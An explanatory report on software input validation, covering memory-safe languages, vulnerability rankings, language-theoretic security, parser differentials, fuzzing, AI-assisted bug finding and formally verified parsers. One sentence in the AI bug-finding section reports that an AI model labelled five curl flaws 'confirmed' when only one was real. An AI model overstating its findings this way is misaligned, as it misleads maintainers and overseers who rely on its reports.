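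The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, according to Google (2024), and Vander Stoep puts it below 20% for 2025. The absolute numbers matter because the share could also have fallen if other kinds of flaw had become more common.

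Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why* emphasises that Google achieved this drop without rewriting the old C and C++ code. The number probably fell because people keep finding and fixing flaws in old code. If they remove a constant fraction each year and programmers add few new ones, the annual count shrinks by roughly that fraction. A drop from 223 to under 50 in five years is an average decline of at least 26% a year.

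Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's 5 million or so lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, but if such flaws occur at random, the true rate could be up to about 1.1 per million at the usual 95% confidence level, which is still some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A bigger worry is that the Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to search it. The true gap could therefore be considerably smaller, though it seems unlikely to disappear.

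The one flaw was in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust image library. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, had surrounded the affected block with memory that programs cannot access, so the error caused a crash and attackers could not have exploited it. Google had kept this older protection even though Rust was supposed to prevent such errors outside `unsafe` blocks.

### A solved problem near the top of the list

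MITRE's annual ranking, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), nevertheless puts cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second, up from third the year before. The ranking draws on 39,080 CVE records (entries in the standard public register of known vulnerabilities), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). There is no 2026 list yet, as MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) mentions none up to late October and the 2025 list came out in December.

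Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which compares SQL injection with attacks on language models, says that people now rarely see SQL injection in websites. The two statements don't contradict each other, because they are based on counts of different things.

*2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* explains that MITRE's score combines the number of CVE records for a weakness with their average severity. Neither depends on how many websites use each piece of software. Suppose a million hotels use a booking system with parameterised queries, and 500 obscure add-ons, each with 20 users, have an injection flaw. The add-ons produce 500 CVE records and the booking system produces none, although only about one website in a hundred is vulnerable.

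Many flaws in websites never enter the register. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), MITRE's Alec Summers says that many vulnerabilities in custom-made, unpublished software never receive a CVE number. Google's threat analysts say in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that large cloud providers routinely fix flaws that AI tools find in their services and don't request numbers for them. The ranking therefore mainly covers software that people install, while the NCSC's remark is about websites. SQL injection can be rare in websites and still produce thousands of records, but the register can't be used to work out how rare it is there.

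The ranking is also a poor guide to what attackers use. MITRE separately examined 182 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Injection into operating system commands ranked first among them. Cross-site scripting ranked only tenth, with seven known cases, and SQL injection missed the top ten, with four. MITRE cautions that some attacks are harder to detect than others, so these counts have gaps too, but they do show that injection in general is far from solved.

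Comparisons between kinds of flaw also need care, because scores depend on how flaws are grouped. @IT's *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上 「最も危険な脆弱性Top 25」MITREが公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives scores of 60.38 for cross-site scripting and 28.72 for SQL injection. In 2025 MITRE stopped merging detailed categories into broader ones, which split errors of writing past the end of a memory buffer across several entries. Four of these score 12.68, 6.96, 5.75 and 5.21, a total of 30.6. Adding scores is a rough method, but combined this way, these errors would outrank SQL injection.

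### Old code, optional defaults and escape hatches

Old code is one reason that these flaws persist. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical memory error in a C++ file that makes preview images on Android phones. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) notes that the file has a copyright date of 2017, although it is unclear when the flaw was introduced. The flaw might have let an attacker take over a phone without its owner tapping anything. About 43.6% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes, so any of them that contain the flaw will keep it, even if new code is written in Rust.

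New code can have the old flaws too, because the safe method is often optional. Most database libraries accept both parameterised queries and queries with the input pasted in, and the pasted kind passes any test whose input contains no quotation mark. Trusted Types protects a site only if its operator switches it on. Google got its results with a stricter rule, under which code that uses a dangerous function without permission does not compile. Merely offering programmers a safe alternative is a much weaker measure, and Google's figures are not evidence that it works.

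Some exceptions are unavoidable. Vander Stoep writes that banning unsafe code outright is unworkable in an operating system, which has to control hardware. It matters who can grant an exception. At Google a developer has to ask a security expert, while in a small firm the person who wants to skip the encoding often decides whether that's acceptable. Wang and colleagues counted fewer than eight requests a week on average at Google during five months of the early rollout. By the end of 2020 the company had more than a million JavaScript files, and less than 1% of them had an exemption.

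Google also has advantages that most organisations lack. Nearly all its code is in one shared repository, everyone uses the same build tools, and somebody reviews every change. Wang and colleagues list these among the conditions that make their method easy to apply. Thousands of independent developers write small add-ons without any such shared system, and the kinds of flaws found in their code make up much of the register.

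The US cybersecurity agency CISA puts more of the blame for the survival of well-known weaknesses on organisational culture. Its August 2026 review found that 41.5% of the entries in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities involve weaknesses that have been in MITRE's ranking nearly every year since 2019. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) adds that three of today's ten most common weaknesses would have counted as "unforgivable" under a standard MITRE set in 2007. Help Net Security objects to CISA's explanation because replacing a large body of C or C++ can take years and cost a lot.

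The Android evidence supports CISA's position on new code. Google's Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than its C++ changes, and engineers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Rust's extra checks therefore don't seem to slow development, at least for a company that can afford to train its staff. The objection about cost still applies to old code, and a maker that doesn't pay for the damage its flaws cause has little reason to replace code that works. CISA wants software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, but, as Help Net Security points out, the review includes no solution for makers who refuse.

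## What does theory say about recognising every bad input?

Safe types and memory-safe languages each rule out one class of error, but a program still has to read its input and decide whether it is valid. Engineers in other fields design for known conditions, such as a maximum wind speed for a bridge, but a parser has to withstand any input, as the computer scientist Sergey Bratus tells Farrow (2020) in *Interview with Sergey Bratus*.

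Bratus co-founded language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which uses the mathematics of formal languages to work out what a program can reliably check. In 2011, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* that some formats cannot be secured because checking them correctly is impossible.

### Valid inputs as a language

In this theory a language is a set of strings, or sequences of characters. The set V of valid inputs is therefore a language, and a grammar is a set of rules that generates exactly the strings in it. Suppose a tour company sends the hotel group bookings as names in brackets, and a group may contain smaller groups:

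```
group  = "(" one or more members ")"
member = a name, or a group
```

Under this grammar `(Ann (Bob Carl))` is valid, but `(Ann (Bob Carl)` is not, because one bracket stays open.

Poll divides LangSec into three steps. Designers first write a clear and ideally formal description of the valid inputs, as simple as they can make it. Programmers then avoid shotgun parsing by keeping the code that parses an input apart from the code that acts on it. Finally, a tool generates the parser from this description.

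*LangSec*, a two-page summary of the approach, adds that the code that acts on an input should receive only the parsed result, never the raw text. King's `parseDate` follows the same idea. A grammar also gives people a written definition of V to check the parser against.

### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into four levels. Each level corresponds to a type of machine that can recognise its languages, and the machines differ in how they can use memory.

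| Level | Example | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Dates in the standard form | Finite state machine, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory |
| Context-free | Group bookings with nested brackets | Pushdown automaton, which adds a stack, a pile of notes of which it can read only the top one |
| Context-sensitive | An e-mail address of any length, typed twice without a difference | Linear bounded automaton, which can reread and overwrite a memory about as long as the input |
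| Recursively enumerable | Computer programs that eventually stop | Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory |

Each level includes the languages of the levels above it in the table. Valid dates with four-digit years are regular because there are only about 3.65 million of them, and every finite set is regular. Sassaman and colleagues class the fixed-length packets of ATM, a network technology, as regular. They put JSON, a common format for structured data, at about the context-free level. ASN.1, the notation for the certificates that prove a website's identity, needs a context-sensitive parser.

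A finite state machine can't recognise the group bookings if groups can nest to any depth. If the machine has k states, then among the k + 1 inputs made of 1 to k + 1 opening brackets, at least two must leave it in the same state. Call their lengths i and j. If a name and i closing brackets follow each of them, the machine must either accept both inputs or reject both. Only the input with i opening brackets is balanced, so the machine is wrong about one of them.

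This matters because programmers often validate input with regular expressions, a notation for patterns that in its basic form describes only regular languages. Such a check on a deeply nested format must accept some invalid input or reject some valid input. *A Grammatical Inference Approach to Language-Based Anomaly Detection in XML* (2013) attributes both false alarms and missed attacks in intrusion detectors to such mismatches. The hotel can easily avoid the problem by limiting the depth. If groups can nest at most five deep, a finite state machine needs to track only a number from 0 to 5, and the language is regular again.

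### Questions a computer can always answer

A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in every case after a finite time. Whether a string belongs to a given regular, context-free or context-sensitive language is decidable. For a regular language, a machine can read the string once, taking one step per character. For a context-free language, standard algorithms need a number of steps that grows at most with the cube of the string's length. For a context-sensitive language, the answer may take impractically long.

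Bad software can lose this advantage. Poll describes pattern-matching libraries that try possible matches one at a time. With a badly written regular expression, a string of n identical letters can match in 2^n ways, so 30 letters give about a billion possibilities, which can tie up a server. A finite state machine for the same language would need about 30 steps.

It is harder to tell whether two parsers accept the same inputs. If both are finite state machines, a computer can check by running them side by side. If one has 20 states and the other 30, they can be in at most 600 different pairs of states. The computer finds every pair that some input can reach and looks for one in which one machine accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the machines agree on all of the infinitely many possible inputs. This is one of the few cases where a few hundred checks can show that a system is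 correct for any input.

Sassaman and colleagues note that whether two grammars define the same language is also decidable for deterministic context-free languages, whose parsers have at most one possible move at each step. It is undecidable for context-free grammars in general, so no algorithm can compare every pair correctly.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The reason goes back to the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that no algorithm can answer this in every case. Suppose somebody had written a function `halts` that always could. A programmer could then write this:

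```
function contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    else: stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so `halts` can't exist.

A tool that could always tell whether two context-free grammars generate the same strings would solve the halting problem. For any program and input, one can construct a context-free grammar that generates every string except a complete, correct record of the program running on that input until it stops. If the program never stops, no such record exists and the grammar generates every string. Comparing it with a grammar that generates every string would therefore show whether the program stops.

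Rice's theorem, published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends the limit to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. For example, the hotel might let travel agents upload small programs and want a checker that rejects exactly those that leak guests' data. For any program P, someone could write a new program that first runs P inside a sealed simulation and then leaks the data. The new program leaks if and only if P stops, so a perfect checker for leaks would again solve the halting problem. The two-page *LangSec* summary therefore calls it a losing proposition to check whether arbitrary JavaScript is harmless. Researchers have since proved related limits on filters for language-model prompts.

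Validity becomes undecidable only if the definition of V depends on what an input will do when it runs, such as whether it will ever finish, and designers can often avoid such definitions. Databases, for example, check the grammar of every SQL command without difficulty, even though nobody can always predict what a command will do. Sassaman and colleagues therefore apply these results too widely when they write that validating SQL became hopeless once the language gained recursive queries, because it could then express any computation.

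Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A program with one kilobyte of memory and no further input must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2^8192 steps, so in principle we can decide whether it will ever stop. But 2^8192 has 2,467 digits, and no computer could run the check.

### Checks that err on the side of caution

The theorems rule out a checker that always answers and is always right, but they allow one that makes only one kind of mistake. A conservative checker never accepts a harmful program, but it rejects harmless ones that it can't recognise as harmless. For example, the hotel could accept only programs without loops or repeated calls. All of these stop, but the hotel would also reject many programs with loops that stop. Rust's compiler and Google's safe types work this way, and both reject some safe code.

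The harm done by rejecting valid input depends on whose input it is. A programmer can rewrite rejected code, but a user named O'Brien can't be expected to change her surname because a filter blocks apostrophes. Poll notes that even programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, so tools that search source code for flaws do better commercially if they miss some.

Another option is to choose a weaker input language. Sassaman and colleagues recommend finding the small part of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser for only that part. Their general rule is that an input language should be no more powerful than its job requires. The travel agents probably don't need to upload programs. If they only want to set prices, they could upload a table of dates and amounts, which the hotel could check completely.

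### When two parsers disagree

A parser differential can do harm even if neither program has an obvious fault. Gmail ignores dots in the part of an address before the @ sign, while Netflix treated addresses that differed only in their dots as belonging to different customers. Poll recounts that in 2018 scammers opened a Netflix account under a victim's Gmail address with an extra dot and gave no valid payment details. Netflix then e-mailed the victim to ask for a credit card, and a victim who didn't notice the dot would pay for the scammer's account.

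The authority that issues a certificate and the browser that relies on it may also interpret it as identifying different parties. Sassaman and colleagues describe a certificate that listed several website names. One widely used library read only the first name, Internet Explorer accepted two of the others, and Firefox accepted the certificate for every website.

Comparing which inputs two parsers accept is not enough to find such flaws. A British and an American date parser both accept "04/05/2026" but read it as different days. The parsers must also produce the same result from each input, which is a stricter condition than the equivalence in the theorems above.

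The most heavily studied differentials are in HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. A request to a large website usually passes through several servers. The first may block forbidden requests or store copies of pages, and it often forwards many visitors' requests over one connection, one after another. Each server must determine separately where a request ends. HTTP/1.1, still the most popular version, lets the sender mark the end either by stating the length of the request's body or by sending the body in chunks and finishing with an empty one.

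A request that uses both methods, or uses one of them incorrectly, can lead the servers to different conclusions about where the body ends. Suppose the first server reads the body as 50 bytes long and the second reads it as 10. The second server treats the other 40 bytes as the start of a new request, which the first server never checked. This is called request smuggling, and it can let an attacker reach a blocked page or receive a reply meant for another visitor. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the first server ignores a malformed line in the request, but the second makes the attack possible by repairing the line and acting on it.

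Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024), in *The HTTP Garden*, tested how common these disagreements are. They used fuzzing, which meant sending large numbers of generated requests to many web servers, and compared how the servers read them. Nearly every pair of servers differed substantially. They reported more than 100 bugs, of which the makers fixed 68, and judged 39 to be exploitable. Many of the other differences are harmless, and the standard explicitly permits some. A difference may become dangerous only when two particular servers are connected, so a maker that tests its own product alone can easily miss it.

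Two servers may interpret a request differently even if they come from the same supplier. Akamai's *CVE-2025-32094* describes one such case between two Akamai servers, caused by two separate defects. Akamai fixed the flaw and knows of no successful attack.

In *HTTP1 Must Die*, Kettle (2025) argues that such repairs will never end. Even a small bug in how an HTTP/1.1 server finds the end of a request can have severe consequences, and Kettle's team earned over $200,000 in rewards for new variants in two weeks. Kettle wants websites to move to HTTP/2 or later. In *What about http 1 must die?*, a reply on the mailing list of the server software Squid, Jeffries (2025) objects that the flaws arise only in badly designed software and that following the standard's security requirements prevents several of them. This is true of the known cases, but only if every server in the chain follows the rules.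 Moving to HTTP/2 stops the basic form of smuggling, but Topcuoglu and colleagues point out that servers can still disagree about which page or website a request is for.

Their defence is to have each server attach a record of how it parsed the request. The next server compares this record with its own parsing and closes the connection if they differ. They built versions for five widely used server products. This avoids the undecidable question because the servers only have to check whether they parsed the current request the same way, not whether they would do so for every possible input.

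HTML sanitisers, which the hotel needs for formatted guest reviews, have a similar weakness. The Black Hat talk *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) explains that a sanitiser parses the text, removes anything it classes as dangerous and writes the rest out again. The browser then parses the result with its own parser. If the two parsers differ, the browser may run something that the sanitiser parsed as plain text, or the sanitiser may turn harmless text into an attack. The study behind the talk, which has the same title, tested 11 sanitisers in five programming languages. All of them removed some harmless content, and an automatic tool got past nine. The tests used HTML designed to be hard to parse, so they don't show how often sanitisers fail on ordinary reviews, but an attacker would choose difficult HTML too.

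### Weird machines

A booking program might move between a few intended states, such as waiting, checking and saving. A bug can let an input put the program into a state that nobody designed. The program keeps following its instructions from there, and the rest of the input influences what it does next. The input is now in effect a program, with the faulty software as the computer that runs it. Security researchers call such an accidental computer a weird machine.

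Return-oriented programming is a well-known example. Many systems now prevent an attacker from placing new code in memory and running it. The attacker instead uses a memory error to supply a list of addresses, each pointing to a few instructions already in the program or its libraries. The processor runs these snippets in the order listed. Poll reports that typical applications contain enough of them to carry out any computation. Researchers have also built a weird machine that computes without executing any processor instructions, using the way Intel processors handle attempts to access unavailable memory.

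A list of known attacks gives little protection here because one weird machine can run many different programs. Sassaman and colleagues prefer to limit what attackers can use by giving each parser no more computing power than its language needs. A simple grammar makes bugs less likely, but it doesn't limit what happens after one. A date parser with a memory error still runs on a processor that can run any program. This is presumably why they also propose hardware that could operate only as a finite state machine while parsing.

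### "Be liberal in what you accept"

For decades, internet engineers followed advice that seems to contradict LangSec. The 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol recommends that software be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". This advice became known as the robustness principle, or Postel's law, after Jon Postel.

*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains why the advice made sense. The paper was published as RFC 9413 by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design. According to the sentence before the advice in the 1980 specification, people might interpret the text differently. Software that rejected every deviation would often have failed to communicate, and a working network was far more useful than a perfect specification. Many engineers credit the advice with much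 of the internet's success. Tolerance also helps non-experts, such as people who write web pages by hand.

They object to the long-term effects of tolerating errors. If existing programs tolerate an error, new programs that make the same error appear to work, so nobody fixes them, and every later program has to tolerate the error too. They give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely used servers broke off the connection if a browser's opening message ended with an empty optional field. The standard allowed such messages, but browsers had to avoid sending them to work around the servers' bug.

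Thomson and Schinazi think that a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable conditions. If most programs are strict, a faulty new one fails at once and its developers fix it, but if most are tolerant, new programs have to tolerate the same faults. They therefore recommend reporting errors openly, which they call "virtuous intolerance", and updating the specification when it proves unclear. They still want software to survive faulty and malicious input, and object only to guessing what such input means.

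Guessing also produces parser differentials, since two tolerant programs may interpret the same malformed input differently. HTTP/1.1 has a formal grammar, but according to Kallus and colleagues, its standard requires only senders to follow the grammar and mostly leaves receivers free to interpret malformed messages. Cloudflare's *Fixing request smuggling vulnerabilities in Pingora OSS deployments* (2026) explains that its Pingora software, which forwards web requests, deliberately accepts some requests that break the standard because customers have old systems. Pingora also misread where certain requests ended, which allowed request smuggling. Cloudflare's own network was not exposed, but other organisations could have been if they used Pingora as the first server to receive requests.

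Strictness can fail too. BGP, the protocol networks use to tell each other where to send traffic, originally required a network to reset its connection after any invalid update. This was harsh, because the network that sent the update might only have passed on someone else's invalid data. Many operators ignored the rule and discarded only the affected route. A later standard adopted this practice and gave precise rules for each kind of error. That seems the best compromise, because software can be lenient without guessing if everyone agrees in advance on how to handle errors.

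The new advice also assumes that people can update the software, but some devices can't be updated. Thomson and Schinazi's document replaced a draft named "postel-was-wrong". The final version is milder, but the board's approval was still "broad but not unanimous".

### Objections to LangSec

Many existing formats are more complicated than LangSec recommends. Poll gives the example of length fields, which state how many bytes follow. These fields are a notorious source of memory errors, and context-free grammars can't express them in general. *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* (2016) argues that a length field of limited size is still regular, because it has only finitely many values. The paper then checks HTTP messages by running several context-free parsers and combining their yes-or-no results.

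The reply is correct, but a regular format can still be inconvenient. A two-byte length field can specify up to 65,535 bytes, and a finite state machine needs a separate state for each possible number of bytes remaining. A four-byte field requires over four billion states. In practice, programmers use a counter, which is simple enough to check but goes beyond a plain regular grammar.

According to LangSec's website, its researchers wrote a parser for DNP3, a highly complex protocol for controlling industrial equipment, and it withstood fuzzing that broke other implementations. This shows that the method can help with an existing format, although surviving such tests doesn't prove that a parser is correct. Microsoft's EverParse, by contrast, generates parsers with machine-checked proofs.

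A second objection is that well-formed input can still do harm. For example, someone might enter a stranger's booking number, which is valid, and checking it against a grammar can't show whose it is. Poll notes that LangSec mainly addresses faulty parsers, but in an SQL injection the database's parser works correctly. Sassaman and colleagues concede that a provably correct parser can't make a whole system safe, and claim only that it greatly reduces the number of places open to attack.

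Bratus would address injection by applying grammars to output as well. The hotel's program would build its SQL command as a structure, and a generated routine would encode it and write it out. The LangSec website lists a tool that does this. The approach solves much the same problem as a parameterised query and can work for formats that have no such feature, but it doesn't help with the stranger's booking number.

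The effort required is probably the main obstacle. Parser generators have existed since the early 1970s, yet Poll says programmers still write most parsers by hand. Anyone replacing an old parser first has to find out what it accepts. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025) notes that learning a context-free grammar just by testing a program's responses is computationally infeasible in general, so newer tools also analyse the program's code. *Grammars for Free* (2022) argues that a grammar recovered from code can reveal hidden features and bugs. Someone still has to read the grammar critically, because it includes anything the program accepts by mistake.

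Poll replies that the most useful parts of LangSec need little theory. A team can list the formats its program reads, describe each one more precisely and keep the parsing in one place without proving anything. Designing a new language is easier still. *CBCL* (2026), a language in which software agents exchange messages, limits its grammar from the start so that a simple parser can check every message. The designers of HTTP and HTML can no longer do this, because billions of existing pages and devices depend on what today's parsers accept.

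## Can a program be shown to be correct for every input?

A grammar defines which inputs a parser should accept, but the parser may not match the grammar. The most direct check is to try every input, which works if there are few enough. A 32-bit number has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so a computer that runs a billion tests a second can try them all in about 4 seconds. For a 64-bit number it would need about 585 years.

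The hotel could test its date field completely, since testing all 3.65 million dates with four-digit years would take less than a hundredth of a second. A function that counts the nights between arrival and departure takes two dates, and testing all 13 trillion pairs would take just under four hours. A function that calculates a price from those two dates and the booking date takes three, and testing every combination would take about 1,500 years.

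Beyond that size, testers can only sample. If a program passes n random tests, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. A billion passes therefore suggest a rate below 3 in a billion. But there are about 5 × 10^19 ways to combine three dates, so nearly 150 billion combinations could still produce a wrong price.

### Fuzzing

Even crude sampling of inputs finds many bugs. During a thunderstorm in 1988, noise on a telephone line garbled what the computer scientist Barton Miller was typing and crashed ordinary Unix programs. Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So then fed random characters to dozens of the small utility programs that come with Unix. They reported in 1990 that 25% to 33% of the utilities crashed or hung on each version of Unix they tested.

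Miller, Mengxiao Zhang and Elisa Heymann repeated the experiment in 2020. The failure rate was 12% on Linux (9 of 74 utilities), 16% on macOS (12 of 76) and 19% on FreeBSD (15 of 78). The few utilities written in Rust were no more reliable. The original tools were public, so anyone could have run this test in the intervening 30 years.

Coverage-guided fuzzing, which became common in the 2010s, chooses inputs more cleverly. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs and repeats a simple loop:

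```
repeat:
    pick an input from the collection
    change it at random
    run the program and record which branches it takes
    if the program crashes or hangs: report the input
    if it takes a new branch: add the input to the collection
```

A branch is one of the ways a program can continue after a decision, such as an `if`. Suppose a booking file must begin with the letters BOOK and the program checks them one at a time, so that each correct letter leads to a new branch. Guessing random four-byte strings would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average. A fuzzer that changes one byte at a time and keeps each correct letter has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the right position and a 1 in 256 chance of picking the right value, so it needs about 1,024 attempts per letter, or about 4,100 for all four.

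This advantage disappears if the program compares all four letters in one step, because three correct letters then lead to the same branch as none. Some fuzzers get around this by working out which value would satisfy the comparison.

Tests can also cover every branch of a program and still miss an input that makes it fail. The expression `100 / (x - 12345)` has no branches, so one test covers it, but it fails when x is 12345. Fuzzers mostly detect crashes, hangs and memory errors. A fuzzer would not detect the London hotel booking 5 April instead of 4 May, because it has no way to check whether the date is right. Microsoft Research's *EverParse*, an article about a tool for generating parsers, calls fuzzing effective at finding flaws but says strong guarantees are hard to get from it.

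### AI-assisted bug finding in 2026

Language models can search source code for a missing check and then write an input that exploits it, without relying on random changes. In 2026 they became a major source of bug reports. New entries in the CVE register rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Markovic, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026, summarising Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026). The year's total later passed 100,000, more than twice that of 2025 (Clubic, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, attributes most of what it is seeing to AI research.

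Attackers have used only a small fraction of these flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), close to VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities. With only 14 cases, though, the true rate for the AI-assisted group could be about 0.7% to 2.2%. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from its Project Glasswing. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVE records, and attackers had exploited one of those.

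Google's overall figure is lower, at 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The two figures are hard to compare, partly because VulnCheck also counts older flaws that attackers first exploited in 2026.

Garrity concludes that people have overhyped AI bug finding relative to the evidence so far. That may be a fair judgement about attacks, although Markovic reports that attackers began using one AI-found flaw within four days of its disclosure. But exploitation rates are a poor measure of whether software is correct, because they depend on what attackers want and how fast users install fixes. Every confirmed flaw means that the program fails on some input, whether or not attackers exploit it.

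The number of findings is a poor measure of correctness too, because some of them are wrong. According to the blog post *The First CVE Wave* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos initially reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said only one was real. Most of the Glasswing findings are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how many are real.

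The figures for browsers are more informative, because browser makers have fuzzed their products heavily for years. In a VulnCheck post, also called *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity (2026) reported in May that disclosures were up 563% on the year for Chrome and 157% for Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Changes in reporting may explain part of the rise, but it still suggests that years of fuzzing had left many flaws in place. When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, either few are left or it can't reach the rest, and for these browsers the second now looks more likely. Any flaws the AI tools have missed could likewise be beyond their reach.

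### How a proof covers every input

A proof can cover all inputs at once because it reasons about the program's text and doesn't need to run it. Ramananandro, in *EverParse*, a set of slides on the parser generator, gives a small example, shown here in simplified form:

```
multiply_by_9(a)
    requires: 9 × a fits in 32 bits
    ensures:  result = 9 × a

    b = a shifted left by 3 bits
    return a + b
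```

The first two conditions are the specification, which states what must be true of the input and what will then be true of the result. The last two lines are the implementation, the code that runs. The proof shows that the code meets the specification. Shifting a binary number left by 3 bits multiplies it by 8, as long as the result fits. Since 9 × a fits in 32 bits, 8 × a does too, so b is 8 × a and a + b is 9 × a.

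That argument covers all 477 million permitted values of a. A tester could try them all in half a second. Testing the 64-bit version would take 65 years, but its proof is just as short.

In formal verification, a computer checks every step of such an argument. A tool called a verifier turns the program and its specification into proof obligations, which are statements that must hold for every permitted input, such as "this position is always inside the list". A program called a solver then tries to prove each one. If it fails, the programmer can supply intermediate steps or rewrite the code, or may discover that the code is wrong. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a verifier doesn't have to reach an answer for every program.

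### EverParse

Parsers are good candidates for verification because attackers can reach them and their specifications can be short. In 2019, programmers added a missing bounds check to the Linux code that reads the headers of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The file had been in Linux for at least 20 years. Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues give this example in *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (2022) to explain why they generate parsers from a format description, as LangSec recommends. Their tool, EverParse, produces a proof along with the parser.

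The description looks much like a data type in C. Suppose the hotel receives each stay as two whole numbers, which count the days from some fixed date to the arrival and to the departure:

```
typedef struct _Stay {
    UINT32 arrival;
    UINT32 departure { arrival < departure };
} Stay;
```

`UINT32` is a 32-bit number without a sign, and the condition in braces is part of the format. From such a description EverParse generates a C function that works roughly like this:

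```
if length - start < 4: reject
arrival = the next 4 bytes
if length - start - 4 < 4: reject
departure = the next 4 bytes
if not (arrival < departure): reject
return start + 8
```

It returns the position where the next item begins. One field can also determine the length or contents of what follows. In Microsoft Research's example, a size field gives a number of bytes, at most 1,024, and the messages after it fill exactly that many. A tag at the start of each message determines which fields come next.

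Users of EverParse don't have to write any proofs. The tool translates the description into F*, a language for programs with proofs, and assembles the parser from ready-made parts, such as one for a pair of fields and one for a field with a condition. Researchers proved each part correct once, along with the rules for combining them. F* checks the result, and another tool converts it to C, so programmers can use it in existing C programs.

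The proof establishes four properties, including memory safety, which C doesn't guarantee, and arithmetic safety, which means that no calculation overflows. A 32-bit number that grows past 4,294,967,295 starts again from zero, so a check such as `start + 4 <= length` can wrongly pass when `start` is huge. The generated code subtracts instead, and the proof shows that the subtraction is also safe.

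Functional correctness means the parser accepts every input that fits the description and rejects every other input. This is exact acceptance, with the description defining V.

The fourth property is that the parser reads each byte at most once, which rules out an attack called a double fetch. Suppose a parser reads a length of 20 from memory that it shares with an attacker, and checks that 20 bytes will fit. If it reads the length again when it copies the data, the attacker may have changed it to 2,000 by then. An ordinary proof wouldn't rule out this attack if it relied on memory staying the same between reads. If the parser reads each byte at most once, the proof doesn't need that assumption.

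Some formats also need a guarantee about writing messages. To serialise a message is to turn it into bytes, and parsing should reverse this exactly. Microsoft Research states the theorem in two parts:

- parse(serialise(m)) = m for every message m
- serialise(parse(b)) = b for every valid string of bytes b

The first part means that no information is lost, so two different messages can never have the same bytes. The second means that each message has only one valid encoding, because if b₁ and b₂ both parse to m, then both equal serialise(m). Digital signatures are one reason to want this. A signature covers bytes, and if an attacker can re-encode a signed message in different bytes without changing its meaning, a system that recognises messages by their bytes may treat it as new. The original paper, *EverParse* (2019), applied this guarantee to all the message formats of TLS, which comprise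 293 data types.

### EverParse in Windows

The largest deployment described in these publications is in Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several virtual machines on one physical computer. Its virtual switch passes network packets between these machines and the outside world. Anyone who controls a virtual machine can send malformed packets to the switch, and a bug there could give them control of the whole computer. Ramananandro says EverParse code now validates every network packet that passes through Hyper-V in Windows 10, Windows 11 and Microsoft's Azure cloud.

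Swamy and colleagues described nearly 100 kinds of message from four protocols in about 5,000 lines. EverParse turned these into more than 23,000 lines of verified C in 82 seconds. To be accepted into Windows, the new code could use at most 2% more processor cycles per byte than the old code. It met this limit and was sometimes slightly faster, because the old code made extra copies of the data to guard against double fetches. Microsoft has not published the detailed measurements.

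A separate security team reviewed and fuzzed the parsers without finding a bug. Several fuzzers then stopped being useful for testing the rest of the switch, because the new parsers rejected everything they sent. The researchers began using their format descriptions to help the fuzzers generate valid packets. The rest of the switch still needed testing because verifying the parsers did not verify the code that processes the packets they accept, and Swamy and colleagues do not claim to have verified the whole switch.

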